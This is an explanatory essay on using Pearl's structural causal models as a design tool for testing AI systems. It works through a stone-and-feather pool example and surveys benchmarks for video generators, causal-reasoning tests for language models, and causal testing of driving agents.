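# Structural causal models as a design tool for tests of AI systems

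## Causal graphs, structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of which things in a situation depend on which others, and by what rule. It consists of a set of variables, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each dependent variable that gives its value from the values of its causes. Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1990s, and epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists have since used it to work out the effects of treatments and policies. It is also well suited to testing AI systems. A tester writes down how a small part of the world works, asks the system for content with one condition set first to one value and then to another, and checks whether the rest of the content changes as the equations require.

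In a simple case from video generation, *VACT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave three text-to-video generators (OpenAI's Sora, CogVideoX-2 and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha) a prompt about a stone thrown into a swimming pool, and then the same prompt with a feather in place of the stone. All three generators produced a noticeable splash both times, although a feather is too light to cause one.

Diagnosing the fault requires comparing the two clips, which shows that the splash stayed the same when the object's density, which should control it, changed. The stone clip looks right, but it would look just as right if the generator added a splash to anything that touches water. The feather clip contains a visible mistake, but one mistake might be a stray bad sample. Yang and colleagues object to PhyGenBench, an earlier benchmark that checked videos against 27 physical laws chosen by people, on the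 grounds that a generator can pass on the stone without having learned anything about density.

They attribute the failure to training data. As support, they report about 180 million Google results for videos of stones thrown into water and about 31 million for feathers, which is a crude proxy for what was in any generator's training set. It is more telling that the language model GPT-4o described both scenes correctly in text, with the feather settling on the surface without a big splash, so the relevant fact was not obscure.

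The pair of clips still doesn't show which difference between the stone and the feather the generator failed to account for. The two differ in density, but also in shape and usually in their speed when they reach the water. To find out which difference matters, a tester has to state in advance what a splash depends on, and then vary those things separately. An SCM is a precise way to state those dependencies.

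### Variables, parents and equations

The oldest ingredient dates from 1921, when the geneticist Sewall Wright began to combine equations with diagrams. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains the idea with a disease X and a symptom Y. Wright would have written

y = βx + u

where x is the severity of the disease, y the severity of the symptom, β the strength of the effect, and u everything else that could affect the symptom. The trouble is that algebra runs in both directions. Anyone may rearrange the equation into x = (y − u)/β, which looks like a claim that the symptom produces the disease. Wright's remedy was to draw an arrow from X to Y next to the equation, and none from Y to X.

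Modern SCMs keep the arrow and drop the straight line. The equation for a variable V becomes

V = f(parents of V, U)

where the parents are the variables with an arrow into V, U stands for influences that the model leaves out, and f can be any function at all. For variables that are simply true or false, f is a logical formula. The equals sign behaves like assignment in a programming language: the right-hand side fixes the left, and not the other way round.

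Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, set out the full definition in its current form in 2025. An SCM has four components:

- **U**, the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- **V**, the endogenous variables, whose values come from other variables in the model, whether in U or in V.
- **F**, a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, each taking that variable's parents and its share of U as inputs.
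- **P(U)**, a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

All the chance in the model sits in that last component. Once the exogenous variables have their values, everything else follows by calculation.

An exogenous variable is a part of the physical situation that the modeller has decided not to explain, such as the angle at which an object meets the water. It is easy to confuse with the error term of a regression, but Pearl insists on the difference. A regression residual is a by-product of the fitting procedure and is uncorrelated with the regressors by construction. Two exogenous variables may be correlated because of a hidden common source, in which case modellers conventionally join the variables they affect with a dashed, two-headed arrow.

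A tester needs a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows connect variables and no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Because there are no cycles, anyone can start with the variables that have no parents and compute the rest one after another, in an order that makes every needed value available.

An arrow in a causal graph means only that one variable may directly influence another. A missing arrow makes the stronger claim that there is no direct influence. Someone studying a population from records must mostly assume these claims, because they cannot be checked one at a time. A tester is better placed because each missing arrow gives a testable prediction that the second variable should not change when the tester changes the first and holds the remaining variables fixed.

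To be "structural", the equations must also be autonomous, meaning that changing one of them would leave the others unchanged. If the rule linking density to splash shifted whenever people changed how they throw, nobody could use today's rule to predict what would happen under a new way of throwing.

The idea of autonomy came from econometrics in the 1940s and 1950s, in work by Trygve Haavelmo, Herbert Simon and others. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed representing an intervention by deleting an equation from the model. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) combined these ideas with DAGs, left the form of the functions unspecified, and gave graphical tests for when a causal effect can be calculated from non-experimental data. His book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) became the standard account.

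### The pool as a structural causal model

Yang and colleagues draw a graph for objects thrown into a swimming pool, in which density decides whether the object sinks, and density, size and speed together decide the splash. The following model is an illustration, a cut-down relative of theirs with invented rules. It has six variables, each true or false:

- Sink = Dense
- Splash = Dense AND (Large OR Fast)
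- Ripples = Splash

Dense, Large and Fast have no parents, so they are the root variables, which a tester sets. The rules determine the other three variables. In Pearl's notation, each root still has its own equation, such as Dense = U, where U is determined outside the model. The outcome rules contain no noise, so every combination of root values has exactly one correct result.

| Dense | Large | Fast | Sink | Splash | Ripples |
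|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The physics is rough. Under these rules, a beach ball thrown hard at the water makes no spray, though a real one would make some. It matters more here that the rules are explicit enough to be checked and found wrong.

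Five arrows connect the six variables: Dense → Sink, Dense → Splash, Large → Splash, Fast → Splash and Splash → Ripples. The other ten of the fifteen possible pairs have no arrow, which means that neither variable in the pair directly affects the other. For instance, there is no arrow from Large to Sink because a dense object sinks whatever its size, and none from Fast to Ripples because speed affects the ripples only through the splash.

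The table also shows that speed affects the splash only for small, dense objects, when we compare rows that differ only in Fast. Speed makes no difference for other objects because light ones never splash and large, dense ones always do.

### Seeing and setting

Suppose somebody has an archive of 1,000 film clips of things landing in pools, and wants to learn from it how much speed contributes to splashing. Half the objects are dense. People tend to hurl stones and toss feathers, so 90% of the dense objects fly fast and only 20% of the light ones do. Half the objects are large, whatever their density and speed. (The numbers are invented.) The archive then divides as follows:

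| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 450 | 50 |
| Light | 100 | 400 |

Of the 550 fast clips, the 450 with dense objects show a splash and the 100 with light ones don't. The probability of a splash among fast clips is therefore

P(Splash | Fast) = 450/550 = 0.82

In the slow clips, a splash requires an object that is both dense and large. Only 25 of the 450 clips have one, so the proportion with a splash is 25/450, or about 0.06. Based on the archive, throwing an object fast raises the chance of a splash by about 76 percentage points.

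Now suppose that instead of watching, somebody throws all of the same 1,000 objects fast. Only the 500 dense objects splash, so the probability of a splash is 0.5. If the same person throws everything slowly, only the 250 large dense objects splash, and the probability is 0.25. The real effect of speed is therefore 25 percentage points, a third of the apparent effect in the archive. It equals the share of objects that are small and dense, because those are the only ones for which speed makes a difference.

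Pearl writes the second kind of quantity as P(Splash | do(Fast)). The operator do(X = x) means that something from outside the model sets X to x. In the equations, Pearl represents this by replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving all the other functions unchanged. In the graph, the arrows into X are removed. (The 1995 paper mostly wrote set(x) for the same operation.)

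In the archive, speed has a parent, because whoever throws the object takes its density into account. There is an arrow Dense → Fast, and an equation that makes Fast true 90% of the time for dense objects and 20% of the time for light ones. The probability of any particular clip is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

P(Dense) × P(Large) × P(Fast | Dense) × P(Splash | Dense, Large, Fast)

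Sink and Ripples can be left out here because the other variables determine them. The intervention do(Fast) removes the third factor and sets Fast = true in the fourth. When Fast is true, a splash happens exactly when the object is dense, so summing over the remaining variables leaves P(Dense), which is 0.5. Conditioning on Fast keeps the third factor, which makes stones more common among the fast clips.

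This distortion is called confounding. Density affects both the speed of the throw and the splash, so part of the correlation between speed and splash does not come from speed causing splashes. Pearl opened the 1995 paper with a farming problem from the statistician William Cochran that has the same causal structure. Researchers want to know how soil fumigants affect oat yields, but the farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choices depend on last year's worms.

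It is sometimes possible to get the right answer from the archive anyway. Since density is the culprit, the analyst can split the clips by density, look at the effect of speed within each group, and then average the groups using their shares in the whole archive:

P(Splash | do(Fast)) = P(Splash | Fast, Dense) × P(Dense) + P(Splash | Fast, Light) × P(Light) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

The plain conditional probability averages the same two values, 1 and 0, and differs only in weighting them by the shares of dense and light objects among the fast clips, which are 0.82 and 0.18.

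Statisticians call this adjustment, and the hard part is knowing what to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion answers that from the graph. To find the effect of X on Y, a set of variables S will do if it meets two conditions. No member of S may be a descendant of X, that is, something X affects directly or through other variables. And S must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X, a "back door" through which association can leak without any causation from X to Y. The general formula is then

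P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s), summed over the values s of S

In the archive the only back door is Fast ← Dense → Splash, and Dense blocks it.

Suppose the analyst splits the clips by Ripples instead. This breaks the first condition, because ripples are a consequence of speed. Clips with ripples always contain a splash at either speed, and clips without ripples never do. Speed therefore appears to have no effect within either group, and the adjusted effect is zero, although the true effect is 25 points.

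Selecting on an effect can also create an association. Dense and Large are independent in the archive, so an object's size doesn't help an analyst predict its density. But if the analyst keeps only the slow clips without a splash, none of the remaining large objects is dense, because a large, dense object would have made a splash and been excluded. This is called Berkson's paradox, and it can affect any analysis that discards some clips before counting the rest.

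None of this works unless the archive records density or a proxy for it. More clips wouldn't help, because even a million would only give 0.82 more precisely. No statistical test could have revealed the problem either, because the same frequencies could have come from a world in which speed really does have that large an effect. As Pearl puts it, "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption".

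For tests of AI systems, the archive corresponds to a collection of clips generated from users' own requests. People who request a fast throw probably request stones more often than feathers, so speed and density will be correlated in the clips. A tester who writes the prompts can choose the speed without regard to the density, which removes the arrow from Dense to Fast.

### Counterfactuals in three steps

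An intervention concerns what would happen in general if somebody set a variable, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one past case, given how it actually turned out. An example is how a particular throw would have turned out had the object been larger. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines the counterfactual outcome as the result of replacing the changed variable's equation with a constant and solving the model again, with the exogenous variables kept at their values in the actual case.

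Nobody knows those values directly, of course, so the calculation has to begin by inferring them. It takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence about the actual case to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation of the variable in question by the hypothetical value.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the outcome from the modified model and the updated probabilities.

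Someone throws a small object of unknown density at high speed, and it makes no splash. Would a large object of the same density have made one?

The abduction step uses the rule Splash = Dense AND (Large OR Fast) to infer whether the object was dense. Large is false and Fast is true, so (Large OR Fast) is true and the rule reduces to Splash = Dense. There was no splash, so the object was not dense. The action step sets Large to true and leaves Fast unchanged. The prediction step then gives Splash = false AND (true OR true), which is false, so the object would not have splashed even if it had been large.

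Now someone draws a new object of unknown density from the same stock, in which half the objects are dense, makes sure that it is large, and throws it fast. The probability of a splash for this new throw is 0.5. The model and settings are the same as in the previous question, where the answer was 0, so the difference comes only from the evidence of the earlier throw.

In this example abduction recovers the one unknown with certainty. With noise, it may recover only a probability. Suppose one throw in ten goes in so cleanly that there is no splash whatever the object, and call that hidden condition Clean. The rule becomes Splash = Dense AND (Large OR Fast) AND NOT Clean. The object may now have failed to splash because it was light, or because it was dense but went in cleanly. Starting from even odds on density, the probability that it was dense falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

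In the counterfactual, the larger object would certainly not have splashed either. If the first object was light, so is its replacement. If the first was dense, its entry was clean, and the counterfactual keeps the entry clean. But if the tester actually throws a large object of the same density, the entry may not be clean this time, and the chance of a splash is about 0.09 × 0.9, or 0.08. The two answers differ only because the counterfactual carries the noise over and the new throw does not. The LessWrong essay *What is a counterfactual* makes the same point about games of chance, where answering the question requires knowing whether the second run gets the same die roll or a new one. To answer a counterfactual question about a generator, the tester needs to be able to hold its randomness fixed between two outputs.

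This is also why experiments alone can't settle most counterfactual questions. Suppose another tester finds that objects splash half the time, whether thrown fast or slowly. It could be that half the objects splash at any speed and the rest never do, so speed makes no difference to any of them. Or it could be that half splash only when thrown fast and the rest only when thrown slowly, so speed determines the result for every object. The experiment would give the same results in both cases. Similarly, Pearl points out that a treatment could kill many patients and save just as many others, yet leave death rates equal in the treated and untreated groups. The trial can't rule this out because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

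### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) names these levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | Question about the pool | Probability of a splash |
|---|---|---|
| Association | In the archive, how often do fast throws splash? | 0.82 |
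| Intervention | If somebody throws everything fast, how often is there a splash? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | This small, fast object made no splash. Would a large one of the same density have made one? | 0 |

Given a complete SCM, one can compute the probabilities of associational, interventional and counterfactual statements in the same way. Yang and Bareinboim write each as the sum of the probabilities of the exogenous variables' states in which the statement holds. For an association, one solves the original equations in each state. For an intervention, one first replaces the equations of the variables being intervened on. A counterfactual requires solving both the original and the altered equations, or several altered versions, for the same state, so it can relate what happened to what would have happened.

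Without the SCM, data from a lower level do not in general settle a question at a higher one. No amount of archive footage yields the 0.5 unless someone adds assumptions about what causes what. Randomized trials can supply the interventional quantities. Yang and Bareinboim describe experimental procedures that can also sample certain counterfactual quantities directly, such as how people who would naturally have chosen one diet fare on another. No experiment can determine others, including the probability that an individual would have the outcome with the treatment and lack it without. In light of this later work, the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* is a bit too strict in stating that counterfactual quantities require the structural equations or at least some of their properties.

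Most of the literature on causal inference is for people who lack the SCM and have only a partial graph and some data. Someone testing a video generator against the pool rules has the SCM, because they wrote the rules. They can therefore calculate the correct answer at every level, and only need to find out whether the generator's clips match it.

Testers who set the conditions themselves need to learn less of Pearl's framework than analysts who rely on observational data. Its best-known part is do-calculus, a set of symbolic rules from Pearl's 1995 paper. The rules convert expressions containing an intervention into expressions that an analyst can estimate from observational data, wherever the graph permits it. A tester can run the intervention and measure the result, and so rarely needs this conversion.

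## Deciding what the causal model is for

In tests of AI systems, an SCM can serve as an answer key, a specification for software, a map of the test set-up, or a set of rules that generated content should follow. For example, a tester who has written down the pool rules could turn them into exam questions for a language model, compare them with the logs of a water simulator, or check a generated video against them. It helps to decide how the SCM will be used before choosing any variables, because the use determines what the tester has to measure and how much can go wrong in measuring it.

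### An answer key

Anyone who has a complete SCM can calculate the answer to any causal question about it, which makes SCMs an easy source of test questions. Zhijing Jin and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to build CLadder, a benchmark for language models. Their program picks a small causal graph, some probabilities and a type of question, computes the answer, and uses templates to put everything into words. The language model reads the story and the numbers and answers yes or no. According to *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), the released set has 10,112 questions covering association, intervention and counterfactuals. Some use made-up words for the variables ("zory affects gwet") so that general knowledge doesn't help.

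The archive of film clips would make a typical question. The story would state that density affects both speed and splash, and that 82% of fast throws and 6% of slow ones splash. It would also include the figures for density and end with the question of whether throwing an object fast makes a splash more likely. The correct answer is yes, because the true effect of speed is an increase of 25 percentage points. But a model that ignores density and compares 82% with 6% also answers yes.

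To catch that shortcut, the tester needs a case in which it gives the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people throw stones gently and feathers hard, so that only 10% of dense objects fly fast and 80% of light ones do. In 1,000 clips there are now 450 fast throws, of which 50 splash, and 550 slow ones, of which 225 splash. Splashes occur in 11% of the archive's fast clips and 41% of its slow ones, so speed seems to prevent splashing. The rules and the true effect haven't changed, so the correct answer is still yes, but the shortcut now gives no.

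CLadder has too few cases of this sort. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many of its questions about average effects give two conditional probabilities first, and that comparing those two numbers nearly always produces the right answer. This matters for how to read the scores, which have risen a great deal. GPT-4 got 70% in the original study when prompted to reason step by step. Vamosi measured 84% for the open model Qwen3-32B, and Clarke and colleagues report that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90% on freshly generated questions. (Small models can still do badly. *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, a 2026 paper, reports that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tests caught GPT-5.4-nano confusing intervention with association more often than the much older GPT-3.5.)

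Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. They also deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, and five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of that margin may come from ordinary knowledge, because many of the stories use real variables. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group, the leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than chance.

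Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned their patterns. They can't confirm this without the training data, and it is complicated by their finding that the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench. Any patterns the language models use on CLadder must therefore differ from the ones the forest used. Their advice to keep the question-writing program private, or at least report how well a simple classifier does on the same questions, holds whether or not their explanation is right.

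A yes-or-no answer is also easy to get right by luck. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead requires a language model to work out the rules of an SCM. Each of the benchmark's 1,300 items comes from a hidden SCM with true-or-false variables. The language model sees tables of results from several experiments, each with some variables set from outside, and has to write a Boolean rule for every outcome variable. A program then runs those rules on the experiments in the tables and on others that the language model never saw.

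Suppose the pool tables all come from experiments with small objects. The rule Splash = Dense AND Fast fits every row. But in a held-out experiment with large objects, it predicts no splash for a dense object thrown slowly, while the true rule predicts one, so the answer fails. The rule Splash = (Dense AND Large) OR (Dense AND Fast) is written differently from the true rule but always gives the same result, so it earns full marks.

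The strictest score counts an item only if the rules reproduce every result, seen and unseen. The conditions differ in whether the model is told the order in which the variables can be computed, and which of them are roots:

| System | Order given | Order hidden | Roots hidden as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 29% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 12% | 3% |
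| Symbolic search program | 60% | 54% | 56% |

With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 found most of the arrows but got the complete set right in only 28% of items. These language models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. They also had to answer in one go without tools, and a model that could write and run its own search would presumably close much of the gap to the last row.

Even the search program scores well below 100%, although its rules fit the visible tables in 98% of items when it is given the order. More than one set of rules often fits the tables. Batzoglou therefore added experiments for 100 of the hidden SCMs until they ruled out every alternative he had found. After that, every language-model answer that fitted the visible tables also passed the held-out experiments, so the remaining failures were cases where the model did not find rules that fit the tables.

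CLadder supplies all the information that a question needs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that it therefore measures whether a model can carry out a calculation. A working analyst must also judge whether the data can answer the question at all. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this judgement in AI agents that analyse data. The agent gets a story and a table of data generated from a hidden SCM, and can write and run code. If the graph and the data don't determine the effect, the correct response is to decline to estimate it.

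All twelve agents in the study could work out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed in how well they could determine what could be concluded from it, and the most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't. On the more realistic of two exams, pass rates for the right-or-wrong tasks ranged from 59% for Gemma 4 26B to 96% for GPT-6 Astra. On a harder exam with noisier data, GPT-6 Astra again had the best pass rate but came fourth overall, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because it stated its uncertainty poorly.

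### A specification for software

An SCM can also describe how a program ought to behave. Software engineers call the method causal testing, and Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, applied it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and to four driving agents that run in it. One of their requirements was that an agent should drive equally well in any car. The test takes four steps:

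1. Specify the model. The testers draw a DAG of the inputs (car, weather, route length, traffic) and the outputs (infractions, score, running time). They need only the arrows, and can leave the equations open.
2. Collect data. Existing logs will do, provided that they include every condition the testers want to compare.
3. Define the test case, which consists of a cause, an outcome and an expected effect. Here the cause is the model of car, the outcome is the infraction penalty, and the expected effect is zero.
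4. Evaluate it. The graph shows what to adjust for, a regression estimates the effect, and the testers compare the estimate with the expected value, allowing for chance variation between runs.

The penalty multiplier is 1 for a clean drive and 0.5 after hitting a pedestrian. Switching from a Lincoln to a small BMW lowered the multiplier by about 0.11 for both agents that learned to drive from recorded data. All of that data came from the Lincoln, so the test found a real weakness. Using only half the runs, with no route driven in both cars, gave almost the same estimates.

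A third agent, which could read the road layout and the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, did slightly better in the BMW because some scenarios place the car on the road already committing an infraction. This happens less often with a smaller car. The test correctly detected that the car affected the penalty, but the effect came from how the scenarios placed the car rather than from how the agent drove.

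Another requirement involved variables that interact. CARLA's documentation gives the driving score as

score = penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share of route outside the lane)

so the benefit of completing more of the route depends on how well the agent keeps to its lane. When Foster and colleagues included that interaction in the regression, they recovered every penalty that they could test. When they left it out, their estimates for one agent were 0.54 instead of 0.65 for hitting an object, and 0.48 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Two tests would have failed although the code was correct.

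They also wanted to know whether a newer version of CARLA took longer to simulate each second of driving. Traffic affects both simulated time and real time, but the logs don't record how much traffic there was. They therefore used route length as an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects the outcome (real time) only through the cause of interest (simulated time) and is unrelated to the hidden confounder (traffic). If an extra kilometre adds *a* seconds of simulated time and *c* seconds of real time, each simulated second must take *c*/*a* real seconds, whatever the traffic. For one agent, the real time per simulated second rose from 4.5 seconds to 6.8, and it rose for the other three agents as well.

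It is not clear that the instrument was worth using in this case. Once Foster and colleagues had recovered the missing traffic figures, they found a median error of 0.001 seconds when they ignored traffic and 0.31 seconds when they used the instrument. One of the four agents failed the test with the instrument but narrowly passed with proper adjustment. However, a tester who can't recover the missing figures can't know that the confounding is so weak.

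The graph in a specification must come from people's knowledge of what the software should do. If a pool simulator ignored density, a graph learned from its logs would have no arrow from Dense to Splash, and the simulator would pass a test against that graph. A learned graph is still useful for deciding which tests to run. In *Reasoning-Based Software Testing*, Giamattei, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) learned a graph from 100 random runs of a driving system and used it to predict which scenarios would end in a collision. They found more collisions this way in two-hour sessions than with either of two established search methods.

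### A map of the test set-up

The BMW result shows that a test has its own causes and effects, which a tester can also draw. Lakkaraju, in *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* (2025), uses a graph with three variables. The first is a protected attribute, a trait such as gender that shouldn't affect how a system treats people. The second is a perturbation, a change the tester makes to the input to see whether the system still works well. The third is the outcome, the system's prediction. If the attribute affects both the perturbation and the outcome, it is a confounder.

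Take a program that labels the sentiment of sentences such as "Amanda is feeling depressed", and suppose a tester wants to know whether spelling mistakes throw it off. In this invented case, the program labels 60% of sentences about women negative and 40% of those about men, and spelling makes no difference. The test has 100 sentences about each. By accident, 80 of the sentences about women contain a mistake and only 20 of those about men do:

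| | About women | About men | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled | 80 | 20 | 48 + 8 = 56% |
| Correct | 20 | 80 | 12 + 32 = 44% |

The program treats women and men differently, but spelling mistakes have no effect on its labels. They only appear to raise the rate of negative labels by 12 points. The tester can remove this false effect by misspelling the same share of sentences in each group, which deletes the arrow from gender to spelling, or by comparing misspelled and correctly spelled sentences within each group.

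Lakkaraju proposes separate measures for the effect of the attribute, the distortion it causes, and the effect of the perturbation. The paper is a two-page outline without detailed results, but the graph is useful in almost any test that compares conditions. Its usefulness depends on the tester thinking of the right variables. In the CARLA study, for example, nobody had initially drawn an arrow from car size to infractions.

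### Rules for generated content

VACT, which Yang and colleagues at Peking University released in March 2025, is the clearest example of using an SCM to set rules that generated content should follow. The user supplies a one-line scenario, such as something being thrown into a swimming pool. A language model writes the graph and the rules, then turns combinations of root values into prompts, for instance a large rock thrown quickly into the pool. The generator under test makes videos from these prompts. An AI model that can interpret video answers yes-or-no questions about each clip, and a program checks the answers against the prompt and the rules. Yang and colleagues tested generators with 60 SCMs built from 20 scenarios, and none of the generators did well.

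Video generators are much harder to test than systems whose answers can be checked against a key. In ReplaySCM a program can mark every answer, CARLA produces its running time as a number, and a sentiment program outputs a label. A video comes with no value for Splash, so a judge has to decide whether a small disturbance on the water counts as one. The conditions are also uncertain, because a generator may respond to a request for a slow throw with a fast one, whereas the number in an exam question is whatever the tester wrote.

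Suppose the judge reports no splash in a clip that should show a large stone hitting the water. The generator may have broken the rule, or it may have drawn a splash that looks more like painted foam. The judge may have missed the splash, or the rule may be wrong. Even if the judge reads each variable correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six pool variables right in only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of clips.

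| Job of the SCM | Systems it suits | Where the outcome values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Language models, data-analysis agents | The system's answer, which a program marks |
| Specification | Simulators, driving agents, other software with logs | Recorded outputs |
| Map of the set-up | Any system compared across conditions, especially classifiers | Predicted labels or scores |
| Rules for content | Generators of video, images or text | A judge's reading of the content |

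The choice also depends on whether the tester cares about a system's ability to reason about causes or about whether its output is consistent with them. Using the causal model as an answer key tests reasoning, while using it as a set of rules for content tests the output. A system can do well on one and not the other. A physics engine makes stones splash and feathers float, but it can't answer questions about why. GPT-4o correctly described the feather's landing, but that is no evidence that a video generator would draw it correctly. Someone who wants a language model to advise on a medical trial should test it on problems like those in CausalDS, whereas someone who wants realistic training footage for robots should check the footage.

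### When an SCM is the wrong tool

Feedback loops are a warning sign, because a DAG can't contain them. For example, ripples push a floating ball, and the moving ball makes more ripples. The tester can sometimes break the loop by giving each moment its own variables, so that ripples at one second affect the ball at the next. But tracking six variables once a second for ten seconds means reading 60 values from every clip, so for most loops it's better to use a simulator or test something simpler.

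An SCM is also a poor choice when competent people would write different rules. Most people agree that a feather shouldn't make a splash, but they disagree about what makes a joke funny or an ending satisfying. A system that fails a test based on such rules may only have different taste from the person who wrote them.

Finally, the tester may be unable to set any conditions, for example when a company hands over a fixed collection of clips without giving access to the generator. The tester can then use the methods for archives and adjust for confounders, but only for conditions that occur in the collection. Foster and colleagues had this problem with CARLA, where they couldn't force an agent to commit a particular infraction. Two of their four agents never hit a pedestrian, so they couldn't check the penalty for hitting one for those two agents.

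## Choosing variables and separating roots from outcomes

A tester who uses an SCM as rules for generated content has to choose its variables, then use the graph to determine which to set and which to check. The tester sets the roots, which have no parents, and checks the outcomes, which have at least one. An outcome can also be a cause. The splash causes the ripples, and in the graph that Yang and colleagues drew, the ripples make the water sparkle.

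Whether a variable is a root depends on the chosen graph, not on whether it has causes in nature. In a test about a flag on a pole, wind is a root, because the tester asks for a windy or a calm day and checks whether the flag waves. In a test about weather, differences in air pressure cause the wind, so wind is an outcome. A test of how sunlight looks on water could treat the ripples as a root and leave out their cause.

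Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that no set of variables is objectively right for a problem, but that once someone picks a set, the world determines which equations are correct. According to *Causes and Explanations*, the choice depends partly on what the model is for. Two testers can therefore draw different graphs of the same pool without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about whether dense objects sink, one of them is wrong.

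### Roots and exogenous variables

Roots differ from Pearl's exogenous variables, though the two are easy to confuse because nothing else in the model determines either. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. Lightning and the match are endogenous, so the model can represent somebody preventing either one. The exogenous variables cover whatever causes the lightning and makes the arsonist drop the match, along with background conditions such as oxygen and dry wood.

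In the pool example, speed is a root, and the thrower's mood is one of the influences on it. A tester who asks for a fast throw overrides the mood's effect and doesn't need to know about it. Other exogenous influences, such as the angle of entry, act directly on the outcomes. A deterministic model leaves these out or assumes they stay the same.

In a deterministic model, the roots therefore fix everything else, and anyone can rewrite each outcome as a function of the roots alone by substituting one rule into another. Putting the rule for Splash into the rule for Ripples gives

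Ripples = Dense AND (Large OR Fast)

Suppose the tester adds a root called Sunny and the rule Sparkle = Ripples AND Sunny. Substitution gives Sparkle = Dense AND (Large OR Fast) AND Sunny, which is true for three of the sixteen combinations of root values.

The original rules are still worth keeping. If a generator wrongly leaves out a splash and also leaves out the ripples, that is two mistakes under the substituted rules, but under the original rules only the missing splash is a mistake. Substitution also can't remove noise, such as the occasional clean entry that makes no splash.

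### What makes a variable usable

*Discovering Agents* (2022) sets a general requirement: it should be clear how to measure a variable and how to intervene on it. For video, Yang and colleagues turn this into four conditions. A factor should be visible, have a yes-or-no value, not depend on the other factors, and always produce its effect rather than only make it more likely. Each condition makes the test easier to run but excludes something a tester might want to know.

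A variable that is easier to see in a video can explain less about the outcome, as in their scenario of a knife slicing through butter. OpenAI's o1, the language model that wrote their causal models, first proposed the factor "Butter is cold and firm". When it reviewed its answer, it switched to "Butter is in block form", because temperature is hard to see in a video. But a knife meets much more resistance in cold butter than in soft butter, and a block can be either.

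Yang and colleagues also fault a human annotator for proposing "the densities of the liquids differ greatly" for a scene where someone pours one liquid into another. They consider this unobservable, although density is a root in their own pool graph. They explain this by saying that visibility is relative and that a viewer can infer an object's density from its material. A viewer can do so for a stone and a feather, or for honey and water, but not for two clear liquids, so whether density is visible depends on which objects the tester plans to use.

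Generators may most need testing on hidden properties. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of paired driving and robot-arm videos, kept an object's mass as a variable even though a light cup and a heavy block can look equally heavy in the opening frame. The generators did worse on mass than on any other variable. A tester can include such a property by stating it in the prompt and checking only its effects, but then cannot confirm that the generator registered it.

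Independent roots must allow every combination of their values, so density makes a better root than weight for the pool. Size and weight are hard to vary separately, because a boulder can't weigh as little as a feather. Size and density combine freely. A boulder is large and dense, a pebble is small and dense, a beach ball is large with low density, and a feather is small with low density. The drawback is that a tester who cares about weight has to calculate it from size and density.

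Effects that always follow their causes are convenient because a single clip can contradict a rule. But many everyday causes only change the probability of an effect. A glass that falls off a table may or may not break, so a deterministic model has to exclude this case or replace it with an extreme one, such as a glass that falls from a roof onto concrete. The extreme case has a clear outcome, but it is probably also easier for a generator to get right.

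Cai and colleagues instead had two specialists, one in driving and one in robot arms, each watch 500 real clips and note what could change the visible result. Between them they proposed 32 variables and kept only those that worked through a real physical mechanism, applied to both cars and robot arms, and could change while everything else stayed fixed. Rejections and mergers left 18 categories, which they grouped into six types, such as surface friction and how hard the agent pushes or brakes.

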